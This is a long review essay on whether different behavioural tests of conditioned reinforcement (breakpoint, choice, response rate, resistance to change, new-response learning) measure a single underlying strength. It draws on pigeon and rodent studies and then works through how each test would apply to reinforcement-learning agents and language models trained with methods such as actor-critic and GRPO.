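An animal with a high breakpoint keeps working as each reward requires more responses, so its breakpoint might also predict how long it keeps responding after the rewards stop. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 adults with disabilities. Nearly all of them rolled a die to earn a snack or music they had chosen. The researchers measured each person's breakpoint, trained the person with a fixed response requirement and then stopped the rewards.

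People with higher breakpoints reached somewhat higher response rates after the rewards stopped (a correlation of 0.30) and took somewhat longer to quit (0.23). But breakpoints did not predict people's peak response rate as a proportion of their baseline rate (−0.05), the measure closest to resistance to change. No statistical model explained more than 30% of the variation in persistence, even when it included the training price and how much of the reward people had consumed just beforehand.

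This experiment gave each person only one reward and compared results across people, so part of the correlation may reflect how willing each person is to keep rolling a die. It doesn't show whether the reward with the higher breakpoint would produce more persistent behavior in the same individual. Thrailkill's small effect of token rate on resistance to change doesn't show this either, because each of those tokens could be exchanged for the same amount of food. Experimenters could test this with Tan and Hackenberg's three tokens by training a pigeon with each token in a separate component, keeping it equally hungry and thirsty throughout, and then disrupting its pecking.

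## Why do the tests disagree?

If every test score depended only on the same hidden strength and rose whenever that strength rose, two tests could never rank a pair of stimuli in opposite orders. Doubling the strength might double one score and raise the other by only a tenth, but both tests would still rank the stronger stimulus higher.

Experimenters have found opposite orders, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Something besides the stimulus may affect one of the tests, or a stimulus may acquire several properties that affect the tests differently. Some researchers doubt that there is any strength to measure.

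### What a reversal proves

A tie on one test is weaker evidence against a single underlying strength than a reversal between tests. When Shahan and Podlesnik made one signal more valuable and kept the food similar, pigeons observed faster for it but not more persistently. A single strength could produce that result if the resistance test were too insensitive to detect the difference, but it could not make the same signal reliably better on one test and reliably worse on another. This argument also requires both tests to concern the same stimulus, and they don't when an experimenter compares choice of a single key with resistance in a whole component.

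In Schuster's experiment, for example, pigeons pecked faster in the terminal link with added brief stimuli, but they made only 39% of their initial-link pecks on the key that led to it. If reinforcer strength alone determined both results, it would have to be greater in that terminal link to explain the pecking and smaller to explain the choice.

A single value for the terminal link could explain both results if something else also affected response rate. Suppose the terminal link is worth 4 units with the added stimuli and 5 without them, perhaps because pigeons dislike having to peck fast. Suppose also that a pigeon's pecks per minute equal ten times that value, plus 40 when a ratio schedule encourages speed. The pigeon then pecks 80 times a minute with the added stimuli (40 + 40) and 50 times without them. But if it divides its choices in proportion to value, it chooses the added stimuli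 only 4/9 of the time, or 44%.

A second hidden property would also be enough to explain the reversal. The brief stimuli might acquire some excitement through food that affects pecking but not choice, and this could produce the extra 40 pecks. Because both explanations give the same numbers, an experimenter has to change the suspected influence and see whether the reversal goes away. Squires did this by replacing the ratio schedule, and the pigeons' avoidance disappeared.

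### One value and imperfect tests

The simplest explanation of the disagreements is that a stimulus acquires one conditioned value from the food it signals, but each test's result also depends on something else. If so, the tests should rank stimuli the same way once experimenters hold the other influences constant. Nevin and Grace defend an ambitious version of this view. They intend their single construct, which excludes response rate, to unify the strength of learning with the value of incentives (roughly, how well a pigeon has learned that red means food and how much it wants the food).

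There is good independent evidence that response rate depends on more than a stimulus's conditioned value. The schedule, the alternatives and the neighboring components all affect it, and a stimulus can increase responding without having any conditioned value. A flash just after a peck may help the pigeon remember that peck when food arrives later, which psychologists call marking. A light that fills the gap between peck and food may help the pigeon connect them, which is called bridging. Both processes need food to follow eventually, so they can distort response rates in a chain but cannot explain why a rat learns a new response that never leads to food.

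Conditioned value also explains results that the timing of food does not. Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, trained four pigeons on chains with three links. In some phases, one middle-link stimulus always led to food and the other never did. The pigeons pecked more in the initial link during these phases, even though the overall probability of food was the same as in other phases. Three of the four pecked faster there than in the terminal link, which was closest to food. Bell and Williams attribute this to the middle-link stimulus that reliably predicted food.

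However, value explains this result only if we also assume that the good signal increases pecking by more than the bad signal reduces it. If the two middle-link stimuli come on equally often and are worth 10 and 0, their average value is 5. Two stimuli that each predict food half of the time would also have an average value of 5, so without this assumption the pigeon would have no reason to peck more with the first pair. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* describes the same assumption in explanations of observing responses, where signals for food and for no food also alternate. The assumption follows from the idea that animals learn more from getting food than from not getting it.

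Devaluation is harder to explain with a single value. Devaluing the food eliminated responding for the flavor-specific cue but not for the ordinary food cue, although rats work about equally for both while they want the food. The cues must therefore have differed in something besides their value at the time of the test. Devaluation also separates the two things that Nevin and Grace want to unify. After sickness puts a rat off sugar water, the rat still remembers that a light used to precede it, but the sugar water is no longer an incentive.

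Defenders of a single value can reply that pigeons in experiments on preference and resistance nearly always want the food. One number may be enough to describe a stimulus under those conditions, even if it doesn't predict what happens when the food loses its value. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim much narrower.

The explanation would also be empty if researchers named a separate confound for each reversal after the fact. Experiments have shown that changing the schedule changes response rates, so there is good reason to blame the schedule when rate disagrees with choice. There is less reason to dismiss choice probes, because experiments on carried-over habits have given conflicting results.

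### General appeal and the expectation of a particular food

A cue that has been paired with banana pellets may affect a rat in at least two ways. The rat may expect banana pellets in particular, or the cue may have become attractive regardless of which food it signals. If some tests depend more on the specific expectation and others more on the general appeal, they could rank two cues differently even if none of the tests is flawed.

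Rigoli describes general appeal as a cached value, a number the animal stores for the cue itself. A standard learning rule updates that number each time the cue appears:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V is the value of the cue, R is the reward that follows it and α sets the speed of learning. If R is 10 and α is 0.2, the value rises from 0 to 2 after the first pairing, 3.6 after the second and 4.9 after the third. The cue is absent when the rat gets sick on the food in its home cage, so the cue's value stays the same and the rat should still work for it. If the cue later appears without food, R is zero and the value falls by a fifth each time.

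An expectation of a particular food, by contrast, changes as soon as the rat learns something new about that food. Once banana pellets have made the rat sick, a cue that works only by making the rat expect those pellets should stop working, even if the rat has not encountered the cue since.

The rule fits the finding that responding for an ordinary food cue survives devaluation but fades when the cue repeatedly appears without the reward. How fast it fades is less clear. *The amygdala* describes conditioned reinforcement as strongly resistant to extinction, but in the alcohol experiments the preference had disappeared by the fourth test. Rigoli adds that animals may react again to an extinguished cue when they meet it in another chamber, which suggests that extinction does not simply erase the cue's value. Nobody has established whether this also holds for a cue's ability to reinforce a new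 response.

When food is devalued, a cue that came directly before it may stop evoking a response but still reinforce one. In experiments by Robert Rescorla, which Rigoli describes, a light signaled food, and a tone then signaled the light. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals no longer showed their usual conditioned response to the light, but they still responded to the tone. Parkinson's rats, by contrast, learned to press a lever for a cue even though its food had been devalued. The experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

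The flavor-specific cue used by Burke and colleagues isolates the specific expectation only if rats can tell the flavors apart but like them equally. To check this, the researchers offered hungry rats banana pellets together with grape or chocolate ones, and the rats ate about the same amount of each. After 20 minutes of eating as much as they wanted of one flavor, the rats preferred the other.

Brain damage can also affect one of the two properties without the other. In *The associative basis of conditioned reinforcement*, Burke (2009) reported that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, impaired responding for cues that depended on a specific expectation but not for cues that depended on general appeal. In the related experiment that Burke and colleagues describe, rats with this damage responded normally for an ordinary food cue but not for the flavor-specific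 one. Undamaged rats respond about equally for both cues, so the damage cannot merely have lowered a single strength that both cues share.

### Transfer and the new-response test

Another test of a food cue is Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. The animal learns that a cue signals food and, in separate sessions, learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then turns on the cue from time to time while the lever is available and measures how much pressing increases. Pressing does not turn on the cue, so this test measures how the cue affects behavior while it is on, whereas the new-response test measures whether the animal will work to turn it on.

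Either of these two effects can occur without the other. The evidence comes from mice that lack the gene for one part of the AMPA receptor, either GluR1 or GluR2. Nerve cells use this receptor, a protein, to receive signals from each other. In both experiments, mice learned that a light and tone signaled food. The experimenters then compared the mice lacking a gene with normal mice on several tests.

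| Test | Mice without GluR1 | Mice without GluR2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the cue signals food | Yes | Yes |
| Approach evoked by the cue | Normal | Impaired |
| Transfer to responding for food | Normal | Impaired |
| New response for the cue | Not learned | Learned, with more responding than in normal mice |

A difference in sensitivity between the tests cannot explain both columns. The mice without GluR1 might have failed the new-response test because it requires a stronger cue than transfer does, and the cue was too weak for them. But the mice without GluR2 did not show normal transfer, so on this account the cue was even weaker for them, and they should have failed the new-response test too. Instead, they responded more than normal mice.

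An animal can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the cue. The mice without GluR1 were probably not slow to learn new responses in general, since they had learned to respond for food before the transfer test. Higher general activity in the mice without GluR2 is harder to rule out, and it could have raised their responding for the cue. Each gene is missing throughout the brain and throughout development, so the experiments do not show where the two effects come from. Even so, they make it difficult to attribute both test results to a single value.

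The approach results agree with what Villaruel and Chaudhri concluded from sign-trackers, which kept approaching a lever after they had stopped working to produce it. The mice without GluR2 showed the opposite pattern. They approached the cue weakly, but it still reinforced a new response.

Amphetamine normally makes animals work more for a conditioned reinforcer. A small dose did this in normal mice but not in mice without GluR2, which still learned the new response. The brain processes that amplify responding for a cue may therefore differ from those that make the cue a reinforcer, and two animals could get different scores because of amplification alone.

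It is less clear that these results match the distinction between general appeal and a specific expectation. Johnson, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Targeted deletion of the GluR-1 AMPA receptor in mice*, used a transfer test with more than one food. In normal mice, a cue increased the action that had earned the food it signaled. In mice without GluR1, cues also increased responding, but not specifically for the matching food. For these mice, the cue seemed to have kept its general appeal but lost some of the specific expectation.

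If so, the mice without GluR1 should have learned a new response for a cue. Parkinson's rats learned one even after the food had lost its value, presumably because of the cue's general appeal. The appeal that increases behavior while a cue is on may therefore differ from the appeal that makes an animal work to produce the cue, in which case two acquired properties would not be enough to explain all the tests.

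Experiments on the amygdala, a brain region that helps animals learn about rewards and dangers, raise a similar problem. Burke and colleagues damaged the basolateral amygdala in 12 rats and compared them with 12 controls. The damaged rats learned as well as the controls to expect food after a cue. But they never responded more for the food cue than for a control cue in three days of testing, while the controls' preference for the food cue grew. The damage abolished even responding that does not depend on whether the rat still wants the food.

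Earlier work cited by Burke and colleagues found that general transfer, in which a cue increases responding regardless of which food it signals, survives damage to the basolateral amygdala but depends on the neighboring central nucleus. Because some of their own rats also had damage to the central nucleus, Burke and colleagues could not be sure that the basolateral damage alone had abolished general conditioned reinforcement.

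The specific effects do not match either. Burke and colleagues note that transfer between a cue and an action for the same food survives both devaluation of that food and damage to the orbitofrontal cortex before training. Responding for a flavor-specific cue in the new-response test survives neither. The same expectation of food may therefore affect an animal's behavior differently when the cue is on than when the animal can produce the cue.

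This is a strong case that cues acquire more than one property in rats and mice, but it does less to explain the disagreements in pigeons. Most of the pigeon experiments, including Schuster's and Williams's, used one kind of food throughout, so expecting different kinds of food could not have reversed the rankings. The tokens in Tan and Hackenberg's experiment signaled different rewards, but the birds' need for both food and water explains much of the disagreement there.

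Researchers who favor several properties can answer that cues acquire more than these two. A pigeon may learn how soon food will come, how often it comes in a situation and where to peck for it, and each test may depend on a different part of this knowledge. That is plausible, but a theory with a separate property for every test would explain any pattern of results. Such a theory gains support only when one of its properties predicts a new result. For example, the idea of a specific expectation predicted that devaluation would eliminate responding for the flavor-specific cue.

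### Signposts instead of strengthening

Both explanations so far assume that a conditioned reinforcer strengthens the response that produced it, making that response more likely to recur. Partly because of the results on resistance to change, Shahan explored the possibility that it instead acts as a signpost, guiding the animal toward food. On this account, a rat presses a lever because pressing leads to a light that has led to food, not because the light strengthened earlier presses.

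A later version of the account also covers food. In this version, food and other important events let an observer see what an animal has learned about which events predict others, but they do not strengthen responses. The animal's behavior depends on its expectations and its current state, such as hunger. A light can become important by signaling where, when or how to get food.

On this account, the tests disagree because no common quantity underlies their scores. Preference depends on which option leads to food sooner, persistence on how much food the surroundings predict, and observing on whether a signal helps the animal anticipate food. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* explains Schuster's choice result in a way that is compatible with this view.

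A stronger test of the account uses a stimulus that has often accompanied food but now indicates that the next food will probably come from somewhere else. The animal should repeat the response that produced the stimulus if the stimulus strengthens responses, but go elsewhere if it signals where food is likely. In *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?*, Davison and Baum (2006) ran such a test with six pigeons.

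The pigeons earned food by pecking two side keys. Each session had seven parts, separated by one-minute blackouts, each with a different ratio of food between the keys. Nothing signaled the ratio, and each part lasted only ten food deliveries, so the birds had to discover the better key from what their pecks produced. Food came with a light in the food hopper. After each food delivery or light, the experimenters measured the preference pulse, a temporary shift in the pigeons' choices toward or away from the key that had just produced the event.

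In the first experiment, Davison and Baum replaced a growing share of the food deliveries with the hopper light alone. The pigeons shifted toward the key that had just produced the light, as they should if the light was a conditioned reinforcer, though less than after food. But because the light appeared in place of food, it also indicated which key was providing more food. If the shift depended on how regularly food accompanied the light, one might have expected it to become smaller when more of the lights came without food, but it did not.

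The second experiment separated these possibilities. In one condition, the key that gave more food gave fewer hopper lights, in inverse proportion. Davison and Baum also had pecks occasionally produce a brief flash of green light on a key. In one condition, the green flashes came mostly from the key with less food and the hopper lights mostly from the key with more food. In another, the two swapped keys.

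After a hopper light or a green flash, the pigeons shifted toward the key that had produced it if that kind of light came mostly from the key with more food, and away from that key if it came mostly from the key with less food. When green flashes came mostly from the key with more food and hopper lights from the key with less, the pigeons shifted toward a key that had just produced a green flash but away from one that had just produced a hopper light, even though the hopper light had a history of accompanying food. Davison and Baum concluded that reinforcers have more to do with signaling consequences than with strengthening responses.

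A light that only strengthened the response before it could not have moved the pigeons' preference away from the key they had just pecked. But the light might still have strengthened that response a little. For example, signaling might move preference 4 units toward the richer key, while strengthening moves it 1 unit toward the key just pecked. Preference would then shift 5 units toward the just-pecked key when the light comes mostly from the richer key, and 3 units away from it when the light comes mostly from the poorer one. The direction of the shifts shows that signaling had the larger effect. Finding out whether strengthening had any effect would require comparing the sizes of the shifts.

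A later series of pigeon experiments used red lights on the keys and at first found a different pattern, which looks more like strengthening. After a red light, the birds always shifted toward the key that had produced it, whether the lights came mostly from the richer key, mostly from the poorer key, or from either key regardless of the food. The shift was larger if the red light had also accompanied food.

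Further experiments in the series suggested that the pigeons may also have stayed on a key because the next food tended to come sooner there, since they could not get food immediately after changing keys. When a light signaled that the next food would probably come from one particular key, the birds shifted toward that key even if they had just pecked the other one. On balance, the series supports the signpost account, but it also shows that a small difference in the schedule can easily look like strengthening.

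Davison and Baum (2007), in *Local Effects of Delayed Food*, extended the argument to food itself. Five pigeons chose between two keys whose food came after delays of up to eight seconds. Food from a key shifted choice toward that key, and the shift was smaller when that key's delay was longer, as it would be with less food. But the shift was also larger when the *other* key's delay was longer. If food strengthens the response before it according only to its own size and delay, the other key's delay should have no effect.

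That result is weaker evidence against strengthening than it seems, because preference is relative. A longer delay on the right key should weaken pecking there. If the strength of pecking right falls from 3 to 2 while the strength of pecking left stays at 6, the left key's share of pecks rises from two thirds to three quarters. The experiment with reversed lights is better evidence for the signpost account because relative strengths do not explain why a food-paired light would drive a bird away.

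### Signals that do not help the animal

Pigeons will give up a lot of food for a light that can't help them get any, which one might not expect if animals use lights as signposts. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* describes experiments in which animals choose between an option that immediately signals whether food is coming and one that does not. The signal comes after the choice, so the animal cannot use it to get more food. Pigeons and starlings choose the signaled option even when it gives 80% less food, and rats give up at least 20% of their food for it.

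Perhaps animals seek signals because signals usually help outside the laboratory. That would explain the behavior in evolutionary terms, but it would also mean that animals are attracted to a signal even when following it leaves them worse off. The signpost account would then be hard to distinguish from the claim that the signal has acquired value.

Information alone does not make a signal reinforcing, either. In several pigeon experiments, a signal that no food was coming did not maintain observing responses by itself, even though it was as informative as the signal that food was coming. This is compatible with the signpost account, which requires only that animals follow signals that lead toward food. It is a bigger problem for the theory that animals observe to reduce uncertainty.

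Another difficulty is that the rats worked for a cue after its food had made them sick, even though the cue led only to something they refused to eat. A defender might say that the rats were still hungry and that the cue had come to signal feeding in general as well as sugar water. This is possible, but it is close to Rigoli's claim that the cue has an appeal independent of the particular food.

The two accounts predict the same choices in the experiment by Shahan and colleagues on two observing keys. On one account, the more frequent signals reinforced pecks at the key that produced them. On the other, the birds had learned where to find signposts. The accounts make different predictions only when producing a signal and following it require different actions, as in the experiment with the reversed lights.

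That experiment doesn't show what happens in the other tests. A pigeon that switches keys when it sees a hopper light is using the light to find food within the next few seconds. A rat in the new-response test presses for a light for half an hour without ever getting food. Signposting explains the pigeon's behavior well. It also explains why the rat starts pressing, but not why it continues, unless we add that rats are slow to learn that the light is no longer followed by food.

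### Is response strength a useful concept?

*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* questions the concept of strength. If strength is supposed to cause measures such as rate and persistence, rather than just be shorthand for them, the explanation easily becomes circular. The explanation would be that a pigeon keeps pecking because its pecking is strong, and the evidence that its pecking is strong would be that it keeps pecking.

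Statistical analysis does not remove the problem. Peter Killeen and Hall used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many measures. They concluded that their measures of responding all reflected operant strength. In their model, overall response rate had a loading of 1.0 on strength, which means that rate measured strength without error. According to the critique, strength then adds no information beyond rate. The result is also hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which a schedule changes response rate without making the food more valuable.

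David Palmer has defended the concept of strength for situations where response rate can't be used as a measure. In a word-recognition experiment, the experimenter decides when each word appears, so people can't respond more often, but they may respond faster after a related word. Palmer also uses strength to describe competition between possible actions when only one occurs. The idea of an unobserved tendency can be useful in such cases, although Palmer admits that the term "strength" is imprecise and currently plays no role in experimental analysis.

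Experiments can refute the version of strength that the tests were supposed to measure, in which one hidden strength alone determines the results of two tests. If this version were true, both tests would rank reinforcers in the same order, so a reliable reversal refutes it. The critique therefore goes too far when it argues that experiments cannot settle the debate and that the theory needs rethinking. It is more persuasive against the looser claim that strength is one influence among others, because a researcher can always add another influence after seeing the results.

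Its alternative replaces strengthening with selection, by analogy with evolution. Animals vary their behavior, and some variants become more common because of their consequences. This avoids the circularity if the theory specifies how selection works. But selection alone does not explain why a pigeon chooses one stimulus and pecks more at another. A researcher who prefers selection would still have to predict which consequences affect each test.

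## What would each test measure in an artificial agent trained by reward?

Psychologists have to infer a conditioned reinforcer's strength from what an animal does. With an artificial agent, researchers can inspect the numbers that training has changed and work out which of them each test depends on. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust themselves to get more reward.

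### How a cue reinforces an action without any reward

The closest artificial counterpart of conditioned reinforcement is temporal-difference learning, which dates from the 1980s. As *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains, it extends an earlier model of animal conditioning from separate trials to events in continuous time. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward to expect from each situation s. After each action, it compares that estimate with what happened next:

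δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected. The agent then raises V(s) by a fraction of δ and, in many designs, becomes more likely to repeat the action.

Suppose that a light has often come on just before a reward of 10 and has acquired a value of 8. The agent is in a room with a value of 2, γ is 0.9, and pressing a lever turns on the light but earns nothing. After a press,

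δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2

The light reinforces the press even though no reward has arrived. A reward of 7.2 with no further reward to follow would have had the same effect. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call r the primary contribution to δ and call the change in value, γV(s′) − V(s), the conditioned contribution. When r is zero, they describe δ as "pure" conditioned reinforcement.

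The light keeps its advantage of 7.2 over nothing however good the room is, because the agent subtracts the same V(s) whatever it does. In a room worth 7.2, the press would produce a δ of zero, and an action that led to nothing would produce a δ of −7.2. Subtracting V(s) resembles the delay-reduction idea that a stimulus reinforces behavior only if it improves on the situation before it, but here the light would keep its advantage even without such an improvement.

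### Value function and policy

V is the agent's value function. The policy, which selects the actions, can be a separate set of numbers. A common kind of policy gives each available action a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. With two actions, the probability of the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^−m)

where m is the margin between the two logits. Only the margin matters. Sutton and Barto point out that adding 1,000 to every score would change nothing.

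An agent with both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) is called an actor-critic. When an action with probability p leads to an error δ, the standard rule raises that action's logit by αδ(1 − p), where α is the step size, and lowers the others. If the agent was equally likely to press or not and α is 0.1, the δ of 5.2 raises the logit for pressing by 0.26 and lowers the logit for not pressing by the same amount, so the probability of pressing rises from 50% to 63%.

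The value function trains this policy but plays no part in choosing actions, so the policy's preferences can stop matching the value estimates. Suppose an agent learns to choose a green door over a red one nine times out of ten because the green room gives more reward. The trainer then stops offering the choice, places the agent directly in one room or the other, and makes the red room give more reward. The value estimates become 8 for red and 5 for green. If the policy shares no parameters with the value function, the agent will still choose the green door nine times out of ten when offered the choice again.

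A choice test at the doors would rank green first. A new-response test, with one new lever for each room, would rank red first, because entering the red room produces the larger δ. The two tests would give opposite rankings even with no measurement error. This would not happen in an agent that chose by comparing the rooms' learned values.

The four tests translate as follows:

| Test | Must the agent learn during the test? | What the result depends on |
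|---|---|---|
| New response | Yes | Value of the cue, if the training method uses it |
| Response rate | No | Probability of the action, given the alternatives |
| Choice | No | Margin between the two options in the policy |
| Resistance to change | Yes, if the disruptor is a change in reward | Margin in the policy, and the training method |

### Tests of a frozen policy

Researchers can switch off learning in an artificial agent, which they can't do in a pigeon. The agent still makes choices with its policy frozen, so they can offer it two options many times or read the probability of each choice directly from the policy. They can measure response rate just as easily by counting how often the agent takes an action.

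An agent's response rate depends on what other actions are available, as an animal's does. If pressing the lever has a logit of 2 and waiting has a logit of 0, the agent presses 88% of the time. Adding two more actions with logits of 1 each reduces this to 53%, although the lever and its consequences have not changed.

A frozen agent cannot pass the new-response test because it cannot learn a new response. It may generalize, for example by pressing an unfamiliar lever that resembles one from training. That would be informative about its policy, but it would not show that the cue had reinforced anything.

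### The new-response test with learning switched on

If the agent keeps learning during the test, the result depends on how long the cue keeps its learned value. In the example, the light loses value each time it comes on without a reward. With a step size of 0.1, its value falls from 8 to 2.8 after ten presentations and to about 1 after twenty. Its advantage over an outcome worth nothing falls from 7.2 to 2.5 and then to 0.9. As with rats, the total number of presses depends on both the light's initial value and how quickly the test reduces it.

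Sutton and Barto show a similar decline in a simulation. They first trained one cue to predict a reward, then presented a second cue before the first, without the reward. The second cue gained value at first, but lost it as the first cue lost its power to reinforce.

A researcher could prevent this by freezing the value function and letting only the policy learn. The light would then go on reinforcing presses indefinitely, and the agent would appear to have a very persistent drive. But the persistence would be the researcher's doing. (This arrangement has a practical use. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a language model with a frozen value function as its only source of reward, after calibrating it, and did almost as well as with correct answers.)

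An agent with a value function can also fail the test. Sutton and Barto use the word "critic" only for a value function whose estimates of *later* situations help to train the agent, a process they call bootstrapping. If the value function serves only as a baseline, the agent waits for the total reward that actually follows and subtracts V(s) from it, without using the value of the light.

Many training methods mix δ and the actual total, using a setting called λ. When λ is 0 the agent learns from δ alone, and when λ is 1 it learns from the actual total. In the lever example, the training signal is 5.2 − 7.2λ for a press that turns on the light and earns nothing, and −2 for an action that leads to nothing. The light's advantage is the difference, 7.2(1 − λ), which is 7.2 when λ is 0, 3.6 when λ is 0.5, and zero when λ is 1. Two agents with different settings of λ could therefore assign the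 same value to the light even though only one of them would learn to press for it.

### Language models trained without a value function

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token counts as an action. Developers train such models by rewarding whole responses, for instance for correctly answering a mathematics problem. They once usually used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which includes a learned value function. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned value functions after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without one.

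That model was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a response gets the same signal, including tokens that did not affect the result.

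A model trained this way on programming tasks might often see the message "all tests passed" before it earns a reward. It may become very likely to take actions that produce the message, and a choice test could detect that. But GRPO stores no value for the message that could reinforce a new action. If a new command produced the message but every response earned zero reward, GRPO would not change the model. The model would then fail the new-response test, even if it chose the message over every alternative in a choice test.

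Developers have begun using value functions again. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes their disappearance to the difficulty of training them reliably, and proposes one that reasons in text before giving an estimate. But a value function does not always provide conditioned reinforcement. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the value function extra information, such as a reference solution, but uses its estimate as a baseline to subtract from the actual reward. Wei and colleagues varied the amount of bootstrapping. At their lightest setting, the actual outcome had a weight of about one half or more at every token, while at their heaviest it had almost no weight at the start of a long response.

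A model without a separate value function may still have values. *VIMPO* (2026) describes a method that has no critic but trains a value function implied by the policy. A tester therefore has to know how the developers trained the model.

A new-response test is also difficult to run on a finished model because, as Li and colleagues note, developers normally discard the value function when training ends. The tester has to resume training with a method of their own choosing. If they add a new value function, it has to learn the cue's value from scratch. The result would then reflect the tester's method more than what the original training left in the model.

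### Learning within a prompt

A language model can behave differently as its prompt grows, even when its weights are frozen. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to combine four numbers to make 24, and showed it its earlier attempts at each problem and their scores. After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% when they took the best of many independent attempts. Performance fell when they left out the scores. They conclude that language models can do reinforcement learning within a prompt.

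Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubt this. They kept the earlier attempts the same but reversed, randomized or removed the scores, and the models improved by almost as much. In a test of six models, true scores beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and programming problem. This count is somewhat harsh because 213 of the combinations had no improvement to explain, but 14 is still less than a tenth of the other 147.

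Showing the model an earlier attempt mattered more than the score attached to it. In one model, the share of new programs that copied an earlier one rose from 16% to 34% when earlier programs were shown. The share was about 31% with true scores attached, and still about 27% when every attempt was marked as a failure. The scores had an effect in the expected direction, but it was at most about 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt.

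The results do not rule out a larger role for reward in other models or tasks, and Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models. But their study provides better evidence of what the reward itself contributes than Song and colleagues' does, because they changed only the scores. One of Song and colleagues' comparisons without scores also told the model only to try something different.

Tests that take place in one long conversation are harder to interpret. If a model repeats a new action increasingly often when a cue follows it, the cue may have reinforced the action, or the model may be copying the transcript. A control conversation in which an equally frequent neutral cue follows the action would help distinguish these explanations. For a choice test, the simplest solution is to start a new conversation for each choice. Whatever a model learns within a prompt is lost with the prompt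 unless someone saves it, so it would not amount to a lasting drive.

### Resistance to change in a two-action policy

A researcher can test an agent's resistance by starting to reward the action it had been avoiding. For example, one policy might have a logit margin of 4 and take its preferred action 98% of the time, while another has a margin of 1 and takes its preferred action 73% of the time. The researcher then trains both policies with a reward of 1 for the other action and 0 for the preferred one.

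In basic policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the logits in the direction that most increases expected reward, the average change in each logit is

αp(1 − p) × (difference in reward between the two actions)

The factor p(1 − p) is large when the agent tries both actions often. An agent with a preference of 0.98 tries the alternative about once in 56 choices, so it seldom encounters the reward that the alternative now gives. An agent with a preference of 0.73 tries the alternative about once in four choices. The table uses a step size of 0.1 and average changes.

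| Logit margin | Initial preference | p(1 − p) | Preference after 20 updates | Share of baseline kept | Updates until indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 99.9% | About 310 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.52 | 71% | About 22 |

The logits of the stronger preference change about eleven times more slowly at first. The probability changes about 120 times more slowly, because a given change in the margin between the logits also has less effect on a probability close to 1.

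Choice and resistance therefore agree in this agent, since both depend on the margin. But their agreement does not support Nevin and Grace's view that both come from the value of the situation. Starting from indifference, about 22 updates with a reward of 1 would produce the margin of 1, while about 3,100 updates with a reward of 0.1 would produce the margin of 4. The smaller reward would leave the more resistant behavior, but only because training went on for longer. In momentum theory, by contrast, resistance does not depend on the baseline response rate.

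The figure of eleven also depends on the training method. Wei and colleagues point out that popular optimizers, the procedures that turn such signals into changes in a network, largely ignore the signal's overall size, which could remove much of the difference. GRPO would also reduce it. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation replaces p(1 − p) with its square root, so the ratio falls from about 11 to 3.3. With groups of 16, however, about three quarters of the groups from the stronger policy would contain no example of the alternative. The rewards within each of those groups would be equal, so those groups would not change the policy.

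### Extinction without learning

The standard way to disrupt responding in animal experiments is to stop the food, but this may have no effect on an agent. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, multiplies each change in the policy by the total reward that followed. If every reward is zero, every change is zero, and the agent keeps pressing indefinitely. This persistence doesn't show how strongly the agent prefers pressing, because it would persist just as long in an action it had only begun to prefer.

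Sutton and Barto show that adding a learned baseline leaves the average change in the policy as it was, although it can greatly affect how much individual changes vary. With all rewards at zero, the average change is still zero, so a baseline does not solve the problem. If V(s) is 0.8 and no reward arrives, the error is −0.8 and the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did. The same happens after the other action, so the changes cancel on average.

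The policy rule in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* gives a different result. It adds αδ to the preference for the action the agent has just taken, however likely that action was. The table shows how the margin of 4 would change under each rule when all rewards are zero, V(s) is 0.8 and α is 0.1.

| Rule | After the preferred action | After the other action | Average change per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
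| No baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned baseline | −0.003 | +0.157 | 0 |
| δ added to the action taken | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.077 |

Only the last rule produces systematic extinction. With a learned baseline, a single training run can still look like extinction for a while, because the probability of pressing falls in dozens of small steps before the agent happens to try the other action and the probability jumps back up. These steps also shrink as the value function learns that the rewards have stopped. Pressing would decline reliably only if the actions differed in reward, for example through a small penalty for pressing or a reward for doing something else.

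An extinction test can rank two agents by their learning rules and reveal little about the cue. To compare two cues, a researcher would have to use the same learning rule for both, and that rule would have to allow behavior to extinguish.

### Where the analogy with animals fails

Some of these disagreements might have counterparts in animals. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* mentions a proposal that two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, serve as critic and actor. If so, a rat's choices could also lag behind what it has learned about the value of a cue. But GRPO-trained models fail to learn a new response for a cue, and REINFORCE fails to extinguish, because of engineers' decisions, so these failures don't help explain why tests disagree in pigeons.

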